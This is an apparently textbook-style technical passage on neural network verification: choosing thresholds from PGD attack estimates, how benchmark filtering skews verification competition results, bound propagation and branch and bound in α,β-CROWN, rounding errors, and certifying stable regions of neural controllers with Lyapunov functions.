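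The power-grid benchmark ml4acopf comes closest to setting a threshold from a PGD estimate. It uses networks of the kind described earlier, and each property limits how much a prediction may violate the grid's constraints. According to Ladner and colleagues, the designers adjusted the size of the input changes and the permitted violation until a simple PGD search could no longer easily find a counterexample.

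In the 2026 results, α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 properties, found counterexamples to six, and left one undecided. So about 9% of the thresholds that had survived PGD were false. SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples using only PGD, found none of the six. Some of the six may be borderline, because the competition gave full points for counterexamples that missed an output condition by up to 0.0001. The designers' search was also simple, and a stronger one would probably have caught some of them. Still, the results are a reason not to treat a threshold as safe just because PGD finds no counterexample.

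### How filtering changes success rates

Designers also use PGD to decide which problems to leave out. For the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet collections in the 2022 competition, they removed every image for which PGD found an adversarial example in 100 steps with 20 restarts, and every image that a fast verifier could prove robust. Neither method could decide the remaining images, so a success rate on them is very different from a success rate on all images.

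One of the 2022 networks, a medium-sized classifier for CIFAR-100, shows how large the difference can be. It classified 54.57% of the test images correctly and 40.42% correctly under PGD, and the fast verifier proved it robust on 29.08%. Only the 11.34% that withstood PGD but were not proved robust could enter the benchmark. If a better verifier proves half of these, its success rate on the benchmark is 50%, but it, PGD and the fast verifier together settle 90% of the correctly classified images.

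Selecting problems by a verifier's running time has a similar effect. For a 2026 benchmark of networks trained to be provably robust, the designer first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It settled 95% of them, or about 92% excluding images that the networks misclassify without any perturbation. The designer then picked 60 properties, including 36 that had taken over 100 seconds or timed out. In the competition, the same verifier settled 38 of the 60, or 63%. The competition also had a shorter limit of about six minutes per property, so the selection doesn't explain the whole drop.

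Removing the images that PGD can break also makes errors in verifiers harder to see. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance. If two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation has to provide a valid counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, but a false proof earns the full 10 points if nobody can produce a counterexample.

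The vision-transformer benchmark in the 2026 competition is an extreme case. Its designers had removed images for which PGD could find an adversarial example in 100 steps with 1,000 restarts, as well as those that were easy to prove robust. They warned that the benchmark might therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. No verifier found a counterexample to any of the 200 remaining properties. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported all 200 as proved and took first place on the benchmark. Its answers may all be correct, but a program that reported every property as proved without analysing the network would have received the same score.

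By 2026, the designers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark had changed their approach and kept problems with known counterexamples, which made up about 18% of the benchmark. That year, α,β-CROWN proved 127 of the 200 properties and refuted 33, and SuperSimple's PGD search also refuted 33. On this benchmark, a false proof is much more likely to lose a tool points.

Filtering also makes PGD look worse as an attack. Once designers have removed every counterexample that their PGD search can find, any that remain are ones it missed. SuperSimple's result of zero out of six on the power-grid benchmark therefore doesn't mean that PGD misses all counterexamples on such networks. To measure how often PGD misses them, we would need to know how many properties it refuted before the designers adjusted the thresholds.

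The same problem arises outside competitions. Suppose a company tests a model on 1,000 inputs, drops the 300 for which PGD finds adversarial examples, and proves that the model is robust on 560 of the remaining 700. It can truthfully report that it verified 80% of the inputs it attempted, although it proved robustness on only 56% of all the inputs.

### Records for an audit

Someone checking a threshold later should be able to repeat each step without asking the person who chose it. The most useful item to record is the input at which PGD reached m, because evaluating the network once at that input confirms the lower bound without repeating the search.

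The table lists what to record, with entries from the running example.

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Network and objective | f(x) = ReLU(x) + 3 · ReLU(−x − 0.5) |
| Allowed set | All x from −1 to 1 |
| Source of the threshold | Free, to be as low as possible |
| PGD settings | One start at 0.3, steps of 0.25, three steps |
| PGD estimate and its input | m = 1 at x = 1 |
| First upper bound and method | u = 2.5, interval arithmetic |
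| Rule and tolerance | Bisection to 0.01 |
| Every threshold tried, with the answer | The eight calls listed above |
| Final threshold | 1.504, proved |
| Highest refuted threshold | 1.498, refuted at x = −1 |

For a real network, the record should also identify the network file, random seed, software versions and numerical precision. Two programs can compute slightly different outputs from the same network because they add numbers in different orders. The 2026 competition dealt with this by evaluating all counterexamples with one fixed version of the software. Inputs had to lie exactly in the allowed set, but an output could miss its limit by up to 0.0001 without a penalty. A slack of 0.00005 is smaller than this allowance, so a change of software may reverse the answer.

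The list of attempted thresholds should include those that timed out or were refuted. Trying many thresholds doesn't weaken the final proof, unlike trying many statistical tests until one succeeds. Listing the failures is still useful because the highest refuted threshold limits how much lower the final one could have been. In the example, no threshold below 1.498 is valid, so 1.504 could be lowered by at most 0.006.

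If the tester verified many inputs, the record should give the number of inputs at the start and the number dropped for each reason, such as misclassification, a PGD counterexample or an easy proof. It should also state whether the tester set the threshold before or after seeing the verifier's results. For a fixed requirement, the person responsible for the requirement needs to explain any later change to the threshold.

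## Running the verifier and acting on its answer

Once the tester has chosen a threshold τ, the verifier tries to settle whether any allowed input exceeds it. Most verifiers try the cheap methods first. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* describes the usual sequence:

1. PGD looks for a counterexample from a large batch of starting points. If it finds one, the run ends.
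2. One pass of bound propagation computes a certified upper bound. If the bound is at most τ, the property holds and the run ends.
3. Branch and bound keeps splitting the problem wherever the bound is still above τ. It also attacks the open parts, since a counterexample may be easier to find in a smaller region.

If time runs out during the third stage, the result is inconclusive. The second stage is useful even when it fails, because branch and bound starts from the ranges that the second stage computed for the hidden units.

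### Bound propagation

The simplest form of bound propagation is interval arithmetic, which passes a range of values forward through the network. On the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) + 3 · ReLU(−x − 0.5) for x between −1 and 1, it gives a loose upper bound of 2.5 because it bounds each unit separately, even though both receive the same x.

CROWN, the method behind α,β-CROWN, keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. If a ReLU's input z can range from l, which is negative, to h, which is positive, CROWN encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

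αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l), with α anywhere between 0 and 1.

It then works backwards from the output and replaces each unit with one of its lines. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line where the unit's weight is positive and the lower line where the weight is negative. In the running example, both weights are positive, and the two units receive values from −1 to 1 and from −1.5 to 0.5, so

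f(x) ≤ (0.5x + 0.5) + (0.75 − 0.75x) = 1.25 − 0.25x.

The right-hand side is at most 1.5, at x = −1. This is the exact maximum, and CROWN finds it without any splitting.

The lower line matters in a function such as g(x) = 1 + x − 2 · ReLU(x), which peaks at g(0) = 1. Replacing ReLU(x) with αx gives g(x) ≤ 1 + (1 − 2α)x. The bound is 2 if α is 0 or 1, but exactly 1 if α is 0.5. Every α in the permitted range gives a valid bound, so a program can adjust α by gradient descent until the bound stops improving. This version, called α-CROWN, needs more memory and time than CROWN, according to MathWorks. MathWorks lists eight bounding methods in MATLAB's interface to the verifier, from plain intervals to α-CROWN.

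One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. CROWN also needs l and h for every hidden unit, which it can get by applying the same procedure to the earlier layers.

### Splitting the problem

Interval arithmetic also reaches the exact maximum of the running example if the verifier splits the interval at x = 0:

| Part | ReLU(x) is at most | 3 · ReLU(−x − 0.5) is at most | Bound on f |
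|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The larger of the two half-interval bounds holds on the whole interval, so one split lowers the certified bound from 2.5 to 1.5. Since f(−1) = 1.5, the bound cannot be lowered further. The position of the split matters, because splitting at 0.5 would leave a bound of 2 on the left-hand part.

When the network has several inputs, the verifier also has to choose which one to split. The α,β-CROWN tutorial describes two rules. The simpler one halves the widest side of the box. The other multiplies each side's width by the absolute value of that input's coefficient in the linear bound, and halves the side with the largest product. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of parts of the box at once.

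Halving one pixel's range barely shrinks the allowed set around an image, so for images verifiers usually split on the states of hidden units instead, as the mixed-integer solver does. (In the running example, the split at x = 0 separates the two states of the first unit.)

Each choice of state adds a condition on the inputs, which the bounds must then take into account. Suppose x and y lie between −1 and 1, and an earlier split requires x + y ≤ 0. Another unit receives 2x + y. Ignoring the condition, this can be as high as 3. But −(x + y) is never negative, so adding any multiple β ≥ 0 of it cannot lower the expression:

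2x + y ≤ 2x + y − β(x + y).

With β = 1, the right-hand side is x, so the bound falls from 3 to 1. Wang and colleagues built β-CROWN on such multipliers, which the program tunes the same way it tunes α. MathWorks notes that the method is complete only for networks whose nonlinear layers are all piecewise linear, such as ReLU layers. With a smooth function such as tanh, splitting reduces the error but may never remove it.

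### When to attack first

Suppose the attack takes a seconds and finds a counterexample for a share p of the properties, while the cheap bounds take b seconds and prove a share q. The average time for these two stages is

attack first: a + (1 − p)b

bounds first: b + (1 − q)a.

Attacking first is faster if a/p is less than b/q, that is, if the attack takes less time per settled property than the verifier does.

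Whether attacking first saves time depends on the problem, as results from the 2026 verification competition show. SuperSimple, the deliberately minimal verifier described earlier, runs PGD and then the bounds that are quick to compute. On the sentence classifiers, PGD settled 662 properties and the bounds 161, so attacking first saves time if the attack takes less than about four times as long as the bounds. On a set of malware classifiers, PGD settled 29 and the bounds 120, so attacking first saves time only if the attack takes less than about a quarter as long as the bounds.

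The verifier's settings can change the order of its stages. For the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, MathWorks' example sets PGD to run "after", turns off the separate stage of quick bounds, and splits the inputs. On this benchmark, 139 of the 186 properties are true, so an initial attack fails on at least those 139.

A tester who chose τ from a PGD estimate has even less reason to start with another attack of the same kind. If 100 independent restarts all stayed below τ, then by the 3/n rule the chance that one more run exceeds it is below about 3%. Attacks during branch and bound are more promising because each open part gets its own starting points.

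Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, go further and attack only the parts that the bounds fail to prove. For each of these parts, their verifier, CORA, takes the input at which the bound is worst and checks whether the network breaks the property there, instead of running a gradient search. If the network doesn't break it, CORA splits the part and discards inputs that the bound has already shown to be safe.

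CORA uses a different kind of bound, but the linear bound above illustrates both ideas. The bound 1.25 − 0.25x is highest at x = −1, which is a counterexample for τ = 1.4 because f(−1) = 1.5. The bound exceeds 1.4 only where x is below −0.6, so even without the counterexample, 80% of the interval would need no further work.

### How far the cheap stages get

SuperSimple has no third stage, so its results show how much the first two can do. Ladner and colleagues report these totals for the 3,373 properties in the main part of the 2026 competition:

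| Verifier | Counterexamples | Proofs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 | 1,551 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 | 3,164 |

SuperSimple settled 46% of the properties and α,β-CROWN settled 94%. SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so the extra techniques in a leading verifier mostly help it find proofs.

The 85% depends heavily on the sentence classifiers. Without them, the figures are 66% for counterexamples and 24% for proofs. The proof figure also depends partly on how designers chose the problems. SuperSimple proved nothing on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, whose designers had removed the properties that CROWN could prove on its own.

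On some networks, the fast stages are nearly enough. SuperSimple settled 149 of the 150 malware properties. On a set of small image classifiers, it settled 147 of 180, while α,β-CROWN settled 152. But on a taxiing aircraft's controller, it proved only 14 of 59 true properties. It therefore makes sense to try the fast stages before spending time configuring a complete verifier.

### Acting on the three answers

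Verifiers often report "unsat" for a proof and "sat" for a violation. The competition's file format describes the counterexample rather than the property, so a tester who wants to prove f ≤ 1.6 asks whether an allowed input with f > 1.6 exists. The inequality is easy to reverse by mistake. To check for this, the tester can run the verifier once with τ slightly below the PGD estimate m. PGD has already found an input with f = m, so the claim f ≤ τ is false, and if the verifier reports a proof, either the file or the verifier contains an error.

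If the verifier returns a proof, τ is a certified upper bound, and the tester can stop or try a lower value. But the proof is only as reliable as the verifier. In 2023, Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a vision-transformer benchmark, but Zhou and colleagues note that these results later turned out to be unsound. For an important result, the tester can repeat the proof with another verifier, preferably one that doesn't share code with the first. SuperSimple, for example, would be a poor check on α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT, because it also uses auto_LiRPA, the library behind their shared errors on SoundnessBench.

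If the verifier reports a violation, it should also return an input that causes it. The tester should check that this input lies in the allowed set and run the original network on it. The competition does the same and ignores the outputs that verifiers submit. In 2026, a verifier called Agate received 955 penalties, which its developer partly blames on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. On the sentence classifiers it received 661 penalties, almost exactly the number of false properties. Agate had probably identified these properties correctly, but nobody could confirm this without valid inputs.

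If the counterexample is valid, the tester replaces m with the value of f at the counterexample. If τ is free to vary, the tester then chooses a new τ by one of the rules in the previous section. If τ is a fixed requirement, the network has failed it.

A timeout leaves the property open, and the tester must not report it as safe. The competition gives no points for one. Ladner and colleagues' data on two networks trained to be provably robust show how much the treatment of timeouts can matter. Both classify colour photographs, with a radius of 2/255 and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

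| Network | Proved robust | Timed out | If every timeout were safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wider | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |

The results don't show which network is more robust, because the wider one looks better if timeouts count as safe and the standard one looks better if they count as unsafe.

A run that times out can still give a useful bound. Suppose the tester asked for τ = 1.6 and the run ended with three open parts, whose upper bounds are 1.62, 1.65 and 1.72. On every other part f is at most 1.6, so the run has proved f ≤ 1.72. Wang and colleagues use their complete verifier this way when they stop it early.

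An incomplete verifier can also return "unknown" after it has finished running. SuperSimple doesn't split the problem, so giving it more time wouldn't help. The tester needs a different verifier or a higher threshold.

### "Proved" answers based on samples

The gradient-free verifier SobolBox sometimes reports a proof without computing a certified bound. Its predecessor, *BoxRL-NNV* (2025), shows how this works. The program samples 20 points per input dimension and improves the most extreme ones with a local optimiser. It then treats the highest and lowest outputs found as the limits of what the network can produce, which means using m as if it were a certified upper bound. If no output within those limits breaks the property, the program returns "holds".

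This can easily give a wrong answer. Consider the version of the running example with a very narrow peak,

f(x) = ReLU(x) + 1,500 · ReLU(−x − 0.999),

whose maximum is 1.5 at x = −1. The program's sampling method places one point in each twentieth of the interval, so the chance that a sample falls below −0.999 is 1%. In the other 99% of runs, the highest output it finds is 1, and it reports that f ≤ 1.2 holds.

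SobolBox uses more elaborate sampling and optimisation, but its proofs have the same weakness. Sarthak Das, who wrote it, calls them "high-confidence but unsound". In 2026 the competition credited it with 204 proofs and gave it two penalties, both on a benchmark of networks that generate images of a road. Other verifiers found 12 counterexamples there and SobolBox found 10, so the penalties were probably for two false proofs. It was also credited with nine proofs there, one more than any other verifier. The extra proof may be right, or it may be a false one that nobody refuted.

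Two known errors among about 206 proofs is a low rate, but these networks were well suited to sampling. All but one of the credited proofs were for networks with two to five inputs, and a few hundred samples cover a box with so few dimensions far better than they could cover the allowed set around an image.

### Why thresholds just above the maximum take longest

Branch and bound can close a part only when its bound is at most τ. The bound is the part's true maximum plus some error, so the verifier can close a part containing the highest point of f only if the error is at most τ − f*. It can close large parts with loose bounds when τ is well above f*, but when τ is just above f*, it has to keep splitting around the peak until the error is tiny.

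The following network makes the effect easy to calculate:

f(x, y) = ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x + y), for x and y between 0 and 1.

The output f is always zero, but interval arithmetic bounds its two terms separately. On a square part with sides of length w, the resulting upper bound on their difference is 2w. Proving f ≤ 0.1 therefore takes squares of side 0.05, or 400 parts. Proving f ≤ 0.01, a tenth of the slack, takes a hundred times as many parts, or 40,000. The number would grow even faster with more inputs.

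This case is extreme because the function is flat, so every part is as high as the maximum. Around a sharp peak, only a small region needs fine splitting. CROWN would also cancel the two terms and prove f ≤ 0 immediately. On real networks, however, CROWN's lines leave some error at every undecided unit, and the verifier has to remove enough of it near the peak. With ReLU layers, the splitting eventually ends, but it may produce far too many parts to check within the time limit.

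### Rounding errors near the threshold

The mathematics of bounds is based on exact arithmetic, but computers round after almost every operation, so a network's output can depend on the order of additions. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1.

Rounding also affects the verifier's own calculations. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* presents a method for finding inputs that contradict a complete verifier's robustness claims, and another for constructing networks that make an incomplete verifier give wrong answers. Talbot writes in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that the problem remains because rounding errors still accumulate in verifiers that use standard arithmetic. A verifier can avoid false proofs of this kind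 by rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down. In 2026, PyRAT's developers said that their verifier accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

Counterexamples near the threshold cause a related problem. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample that missed the constraints by no more than a small tolerance. Suppose f* is 1.5 and the threshold is 1.50005. The claim is true, and a verifier could correctly prove it. But the input x = −1 misses the threshold by only 0.00005, so under a tolerance of 0.0001 it would count as a counterexample, and two contradictory answers could both be accepted.

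The 2026 rules keep the allowance of 0.0001 on outputs but limit its effect. A counterexample counts against a verifier that reported a proof only if its output breaks the property exactly, as computed by the competition's reference software. A verifier still earns full points for a counterexample that relies on the allowance, but that counterexample can't be used to penalise other verifiers. In the example, x = −1 would rely on the allowance, so the proof would stand. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference software also rounds, so its result on a borderline input is reproducible but not necessarily correct.

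For the logic-puzzle networks, every input of a valid counterexample must be exactly 0 or 1, so a search that stops at 0.999 instead of 1 breaks the rule. All 14 of SuperSimple's penalties came from this benchmark. Ladner and colleagues don't say whether invalid counterexamples or false proofs caused them, but they reduced its score there from 650 to −1,450.

These rules suggest a minimum for the slack. If τ is less than 0.0001 above m, a verifier that uses the competition's tolerance could return the PGD input itself as a counterexample, although f doesn't exceed τ there. A slack of 0.001 is ten times that tolerance. The minimum also depends on the size of the output, because 32-bit floating-point numbers get further apart as they grow. Neighbouring values are about 0.0000001 apart near 1.5 but about 0.00006 apart near 1,000, where a tolerance of 0.0001 is less than twice the gap.

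To choose the minimum slack for a network, the tester can evaluate the best PGD inputs in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic and on the hardware that will run the network. If the results differ by up to 0.00002, a slack of 0.001 is ample. If they differ by 0.01, the slack should be several times larger, since other inputs may produce bigger differences. The final stated limit should also allow for rounding. If the verifier proves f ≤ 1.6 in exact arithmetic, the deployed program might still output 1.60001, so a stated limit of 1.601 is safer.

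## A complete case: certifying the stable region of a neural controller

A controller that balances a pendulum works only from some starting positions, and an engineer needs to know which ones. Proving that a whole region of starting positions is safe requires choosing a threshold, which PGD can estimate.

### Regions of attraction and Lyapunov functions

The state x of a pendulum consists of its angle from the vertical and its angular velocity. At each time step, a small neural network reads the state and sets a motor's torque, and the pendulum moves to its next state, written x⁺. The upright state at rest is an equilibrium because the pendulum can stay there. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the pendulum settles at this equilibrium.

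The size of this region depends on the motor. Gravity exerts a torque of mgl · sin θ at angle θ, where m is the mass, g the acceleration due to gravity and l the length. A motor limited to a third of mgl can hold the pendulum still only within about 19 degrees of the vertical. From further out, the controller has to use the pendulum's momentum.

Nobody can simulate every starting state, so proofs use a Lyapunov function V, which behaves like a measure of energy. It must satisfy two conditions:

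V(x) = 0 at the equilibrium and V(x) > 0 everywhere else

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x), for some fixed κ between 0 and 1.

With κ = 0.1, V falls by at least 10% per step and drops below 1% of its starting value within 44 steps, so the state must approach the equilibrium. The second condition covers only one step, so a verifier doesn't have to check whole trajectories.

The design of V can guarantee the first condition. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, use either a quadratic function or

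V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + ‖(aI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁,

where φ is a neural network, x* the equilibrium, a a small positive number, I the identity matrix and R a learned matrix. The last term is positive everywhere except at x*. Only the decrease in V still needs proof.

That decrease usually fails far from the equilibrium, so the proof covers a sublevel set, the states with V(x) < ρ. A higher ρ gives a larger certified region, but if ρ is too high, the claim is false.

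### The two-step method and its weak point

Earlier methods checked the decrease of V and chose the level ρ separately. In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021), a mixed-integer solver checks that V decreases throughout a region B around the equilibrium, and a second calculation then finds a sublevel set inside B. In Yang and colleagues' account of such methods, ρ is the smallest value of V on the boundary of B. The idea is that a state starting below this level can't reach the boundary, because V would have to rise.

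If PGD supplies that minimum, the lowest value it finds can be above the true minimum but not below it. This error is dangerous because it can make ρ too large.

A one-dimensional example shows the consequence. Let B run from −1 to 1, and let V(x) = 2x for positive x and −x for negative x. The controlled system moves a positive state x to −4x/3 and a negative state x to x/2. V falls by at least a third at every step that starts in B, so the first part of the proof succeeds.

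The boundary consists of two points, with V(−1) = 1 and V(1) = 2. The true minimum gives ρ = 1 and a certified region from −1 to 0.5, which is correct. A search that finds only the right-hand end gives ρ = 2, and the claimed region is the whole interval. But a state at 0.9 moves to −1.2. V falls from 1.8 to 1.2, as the proof requires, but the state is now outside B, where nobody has checked the controller. If the system doubles every state below −1.1, the state then moves to −2.4 and −4.8 and never returns.

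Even the exact minimum isn't always enough to certify the region, because a state that moves in discrete steps can jump over the boundary without landing on it. Yang and colleagues note that the two-step method doesn't rule out such jumps.

### Choosing the level with PGD and proving it

Yang and colleagues replace the two steps with a single condition on every state x in a box B:

either V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x) and x⁺ is in B.

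If this holds, every state in B with V below ρ stays in that set and converges to the equilibrium. The verifier now checks explicitly that the next state stays in the box. For the example with ρ = 2, it would reject the claim and could return x = 0.9 as a counterexample.

| Method | Minimum of V found | Final ρ | Claimed region | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, exact minimum | 1 | 1 | −1 to 0.5 | Yes |
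| Two steps, poor search | 2 | 2 | −1 to 1 | No |
| Single condition, poor search | 2 | 1.5, after bisection | −1 to 0.75 | Yes |

The last region is also larger than the first. The single condition allows the sublevel set to extend past the box, as long as no state in the part inside leaves the box. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional system that shrinks every state by 10% per step, where V is the squared distance from the origin. In a square box, the single condition certifies all of it, while the two-step method certifies only the largest circle that fits, which covers 79% of the square.

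Their training procedure runs PGD twice in each round:

1. Sample points on the boundary of B and run PGD to minimise V, moving each point back onto the boundary after every step.
2. Set ρ = γ · min V, using the lowest value found and a factor γ above 1.
3. Sample points inside B and run PGD to find states that break the condition at this ρ.
4. Add those states to a training set, and adjust the controller and V to reduce the violations.

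V changes every round, so ρ has to be re-estimated each time. The factor γ lets the sublevel set grow past the box. In the example, the highest valid level is 1.5 and the true boundary minimum is 1, so the best γ is 1.5. For real systems, Yang and colleagues find the largest workable γ by bisection.

The second PGD search maximises

ReLU(min(ReLU(V(x⁺) − (1 − κ) · V(x)) + c₀ · H(x⁺), ρ − V(x))),

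where H(x⁺) is the total distance by which the next state's coordinates lie outside the box and c₀ is a positive weight. The minimum is there because a violation requires both a V below ρ and a failure at the next step. As written, the objective is flat wherever the condition holds, so PGD has to begin with enough samples to hit a violation.

The training loss also needs a term that rewards a large region, since a controller and V could otherwise satisfy the condition with a tiny one. Yang and colleagues choose candidate states they want the region to include and penalise any where V exceeds ρ.

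After training, α,β-CROWN tests the estimated level. If the proof succeeds, the program multiplies ρ by a fixed factor until a proof fails. Otherwise it divides ρ by the factor until one succeeds. It then bisects between the highest proved level and the lowest failed one. In the example, with a factor of 2, the proof fails at ρ = 2 and succeeds at 1, and bisection approaches 1.5. The poor search made the verifier run longer, but the final region is correct.

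Bisection works because lowering ρ only removes states from the claim. A proof at one level therefore covers every lower level, and a counterexample x refutes every level above V(x).

The verifier can also compute a certified lower bound on a minimum, using the branch-and-bound optimisation mode described in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. Each face of a box is a box with one dimension fewer, so this mode could bound V from below on the whole boundary.

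### Verification times

Yang and colleagues proved stable regions for the pendulum, a vehicle following a path, and a quadrotor drone moving in a vertical plane.

| System | What the controller sees | State dimensions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Full state | 2 | 33 seconds |
| Path tracking | Full state | 2 | 39 seconds |
| Pendulum | Angle only | 4 | 94 seconds |
| Quadrotor | Full state | 6 | 1.1 hours |
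| Quadrotor | Six lidar distances | 8 | 8.9 hours |

When the controller sees only sensor readings, a second network estimates the state. The verifier has to consider every combination of true state and estimation error, which doubles the number of dimensions. The networks are tiny, with eight units in each hidden layer of the controllers, so most of the difficulty comes from splitting a box with many dimensions. The proof is also difficult near the equilibrium, where V and its required decrease both approach zero. Yang and colleagues changed the verifier's splitting rule to favour splits at that point.

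PGD also saved them from attempting proofs that would have failed. When they trained the quadrotor controllers to make V decrease over the entire box, as in the two-step method, PGD always found counterexamples. With the single condition, PGD soon stopped finding counterexamples as they trained the lidar version.

For a vertical take-off aircraft, they found that an earlier method's code had checked the wrong set. The code excluded every state with at least one coordinate below 0.1 in absolute value, when it should have excluded only the small cube around the equilibrium where every coordinate is below 0.1. In a six-dimensional box with coordinates between −1 and 1, this leaves 47% of the volume unchecked. After the earlier method's developers corrected the code, training no longer succeeded. A sound verifier can't detect such an error, because it proves the claim only for the set it is given.

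### Training for the verifier

Removing the counterexamples that PGD finds doesn't necessarily make a network easy to verify. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train on the verifier's bounds instead. They divide the box into parts, compute a certified upper bound on the violation in each, and adjust the networks to lower these bounds. During training, they further split the parts with poor bounds. They use PGD only for an additional loss term, which helps remove most counterexamples early.

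They also fix ρ at 1 instead of estimating a boundary minimum. This loses no generality, because dividing V by ρ turns the set V < ρ into V < 1. Training then changes the region by changing V.

For the full-state quadrotor, verification time fell from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds, and the certified region was 16 times larger by volume. For the lidar version, verification time fell from 8.9 hours to 0.8 hours, and the region was 164 times larger. Because that region has eight dimensions, it would be only about 1.9 times as wide in each direction if its shape stayed the same.

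Much of the saving came from giving the verifier the parts already created during training. The lidar proof was unfinished after 12 hours without them, and α,β-CROWN still examined about 2.7 billion parts when it had them.

Tighter bounds also reduce the work. The verifier in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses a limit on how fast the slope can change, like the one discussed earlier for step sizes. Halving the width of a part then quarters the uncertainty due to curvature.

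### Adjusting the levels during verification

Bisection repeats much of the verifier's work each time ρ changes. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by changing the levels during a single run.

They treat time as continuous, so V must have a negative rate of change, written V̇. Their V takes values between 0 and 1 but isn't guaranteed to be exactly zero at the equilibrium, which makes small violations nearby unavoidable. They therefore use two levels, c₁ and c₂, and require that

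V̇(x) < 0 wherever V(x) is between c₁ and c₂,

and that the state moves inwards wherever the boundary of the box meets the set V ≤ c₂. Every trajectory that starts with V ≤ c₂ then reaches the smaller set V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there. The proof doesn't show that it goes on to reach the equilibrium itself.

The verifier starts with a wide band of V, such as 0.01 to 0.99, and computes bounds on V and V̇ for each part of the box. It searches the unproved part with the worst bound for a counterexample. If it finds one, it moves the nearer level just past that state's value of V. For example, a counterexample with V = 0.95 lowers c₂ to slightly below 0.95. The verifier then splits the unproved parts and repeats the process until none remain or the band is empty.

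Parts that the verifier has already proved stay proved, because the band never widens. If V decreases at every state in a part with V between 0.01 and 0.99, it also decreases at those with V between 0.01 and 0.95. If the verifier raised c₂ again, it would have to recheck parts containing the added states. The method also gives up little of the region unnecessarily, because each reduction sets c₂ just below the value of V at a state where the condition really fails.

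Li and colleagues compared their verifier with dReal, a solver for logical formulas about real numbers that earlier studies had often used.

| System | State dimensions | dReal | Adapted α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 39,265 s | 3.9 s |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 1,480 s | 3.6 s |
| Path tracking, high steering limit | 2 | 114 s | 3.8 s |
| Pendulum on a moving cart | 4 | No answer | 76,443 s |

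The new verifier was about 30 to 10,000 times faster on the two-dimensional systems. The two verifiers use different solvers and also treat the levels differently, so the speedup doesn't measure how much time the moving levels saved. In four dimensions, the proof took 21 hours. The rate V̇ is the product of the slope of V and the system's velocity, and linear bounds on such products are loose.

For the planar quadrotor, 58 hours of computation produced a proof that covers only states with V between 0.2 and 0.20001. This is enough to show that a state starting with V ≤ 0.2 never leaves that set, but not that it approaches the equilibrium.

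### PGD in place of a proof

When a proof takes too long, researchers often report that a search found no counterexample. In *Revisiting PGD Attacks for Stability Analysis of Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems*, Havens, Keivan and colleagues (2022) estimated regions of attraction this way, without a Lyapunov function. They used PGD to search for the starting state within a given radius that ended furthest from the equilibrium after T steps, and bisection to find the largest radius at which this distance stayed small.

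Havens and colleagues acknowledge that PGD may miss the worst starting point and suggest random restarts as a heuristic. T is also hard to choose. If it is large, trajectories from nearly all stable starting points end close to the equilibrium, so the gradient is almost zero. With a small T, the final distance is a poor indicator of long-term behaviour.

Li and colleagues call it "empirical PGD verification" when a strong PGD attack finds no counterexample to their Lyapunov conditions. They define the term clearly and mark the affected results in their main table, but the word "verification" makes a failed search sound like a weaker kind of proof. "No counterexample found", followed by the number of steps and restarts, would be a more informative label.

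The label matters for their most striking comparison. Their region for the planar quadrotor is about 150,000 times larger by volume than the best earlier one, or roughly seven times as wide in each of six dimensions. But the full region passed only PGD and simulation tests, whereas Yang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues had proofs for their discrete-time quadrotors. A separate table of "verifiable" levels lists c₂ = 0.89 for this system, but the formal proof succeeded at 0.2, a far lower level.

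Passing a PGD test can still be good evidence. Li and colleagues compared four training procedures on the cart system. The full procedure passed both the PGD test and formal verification in every run, and the other three failed both in every run. One of those three passed the simulation test every time, so PGD detected failures that simulation missed. This agreement between PGD and verification comes from one four-dimensional system, and the larger systems have no full proofs to compare with.

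The hardest system was a quadrotor moving in three dimensions, whose state has 12 dimensions. Even after the controller had been trained on counterexamples for a long time, longer PGD runs with more restarts often found new ones. The controller could have passed a shorter search, so the result of such a test depends on how much computation the tester uses.

More than a million simulated trajectories of the same quadrotor all converged. By the 3/n rule, fewer than about three in a million starts drawn the same way should fail. This doesn't contradict the PGD result, because V can rise for a while on a trajectory that later converges. The controller may well be stable throughout the region even though this V doesn't prove it.

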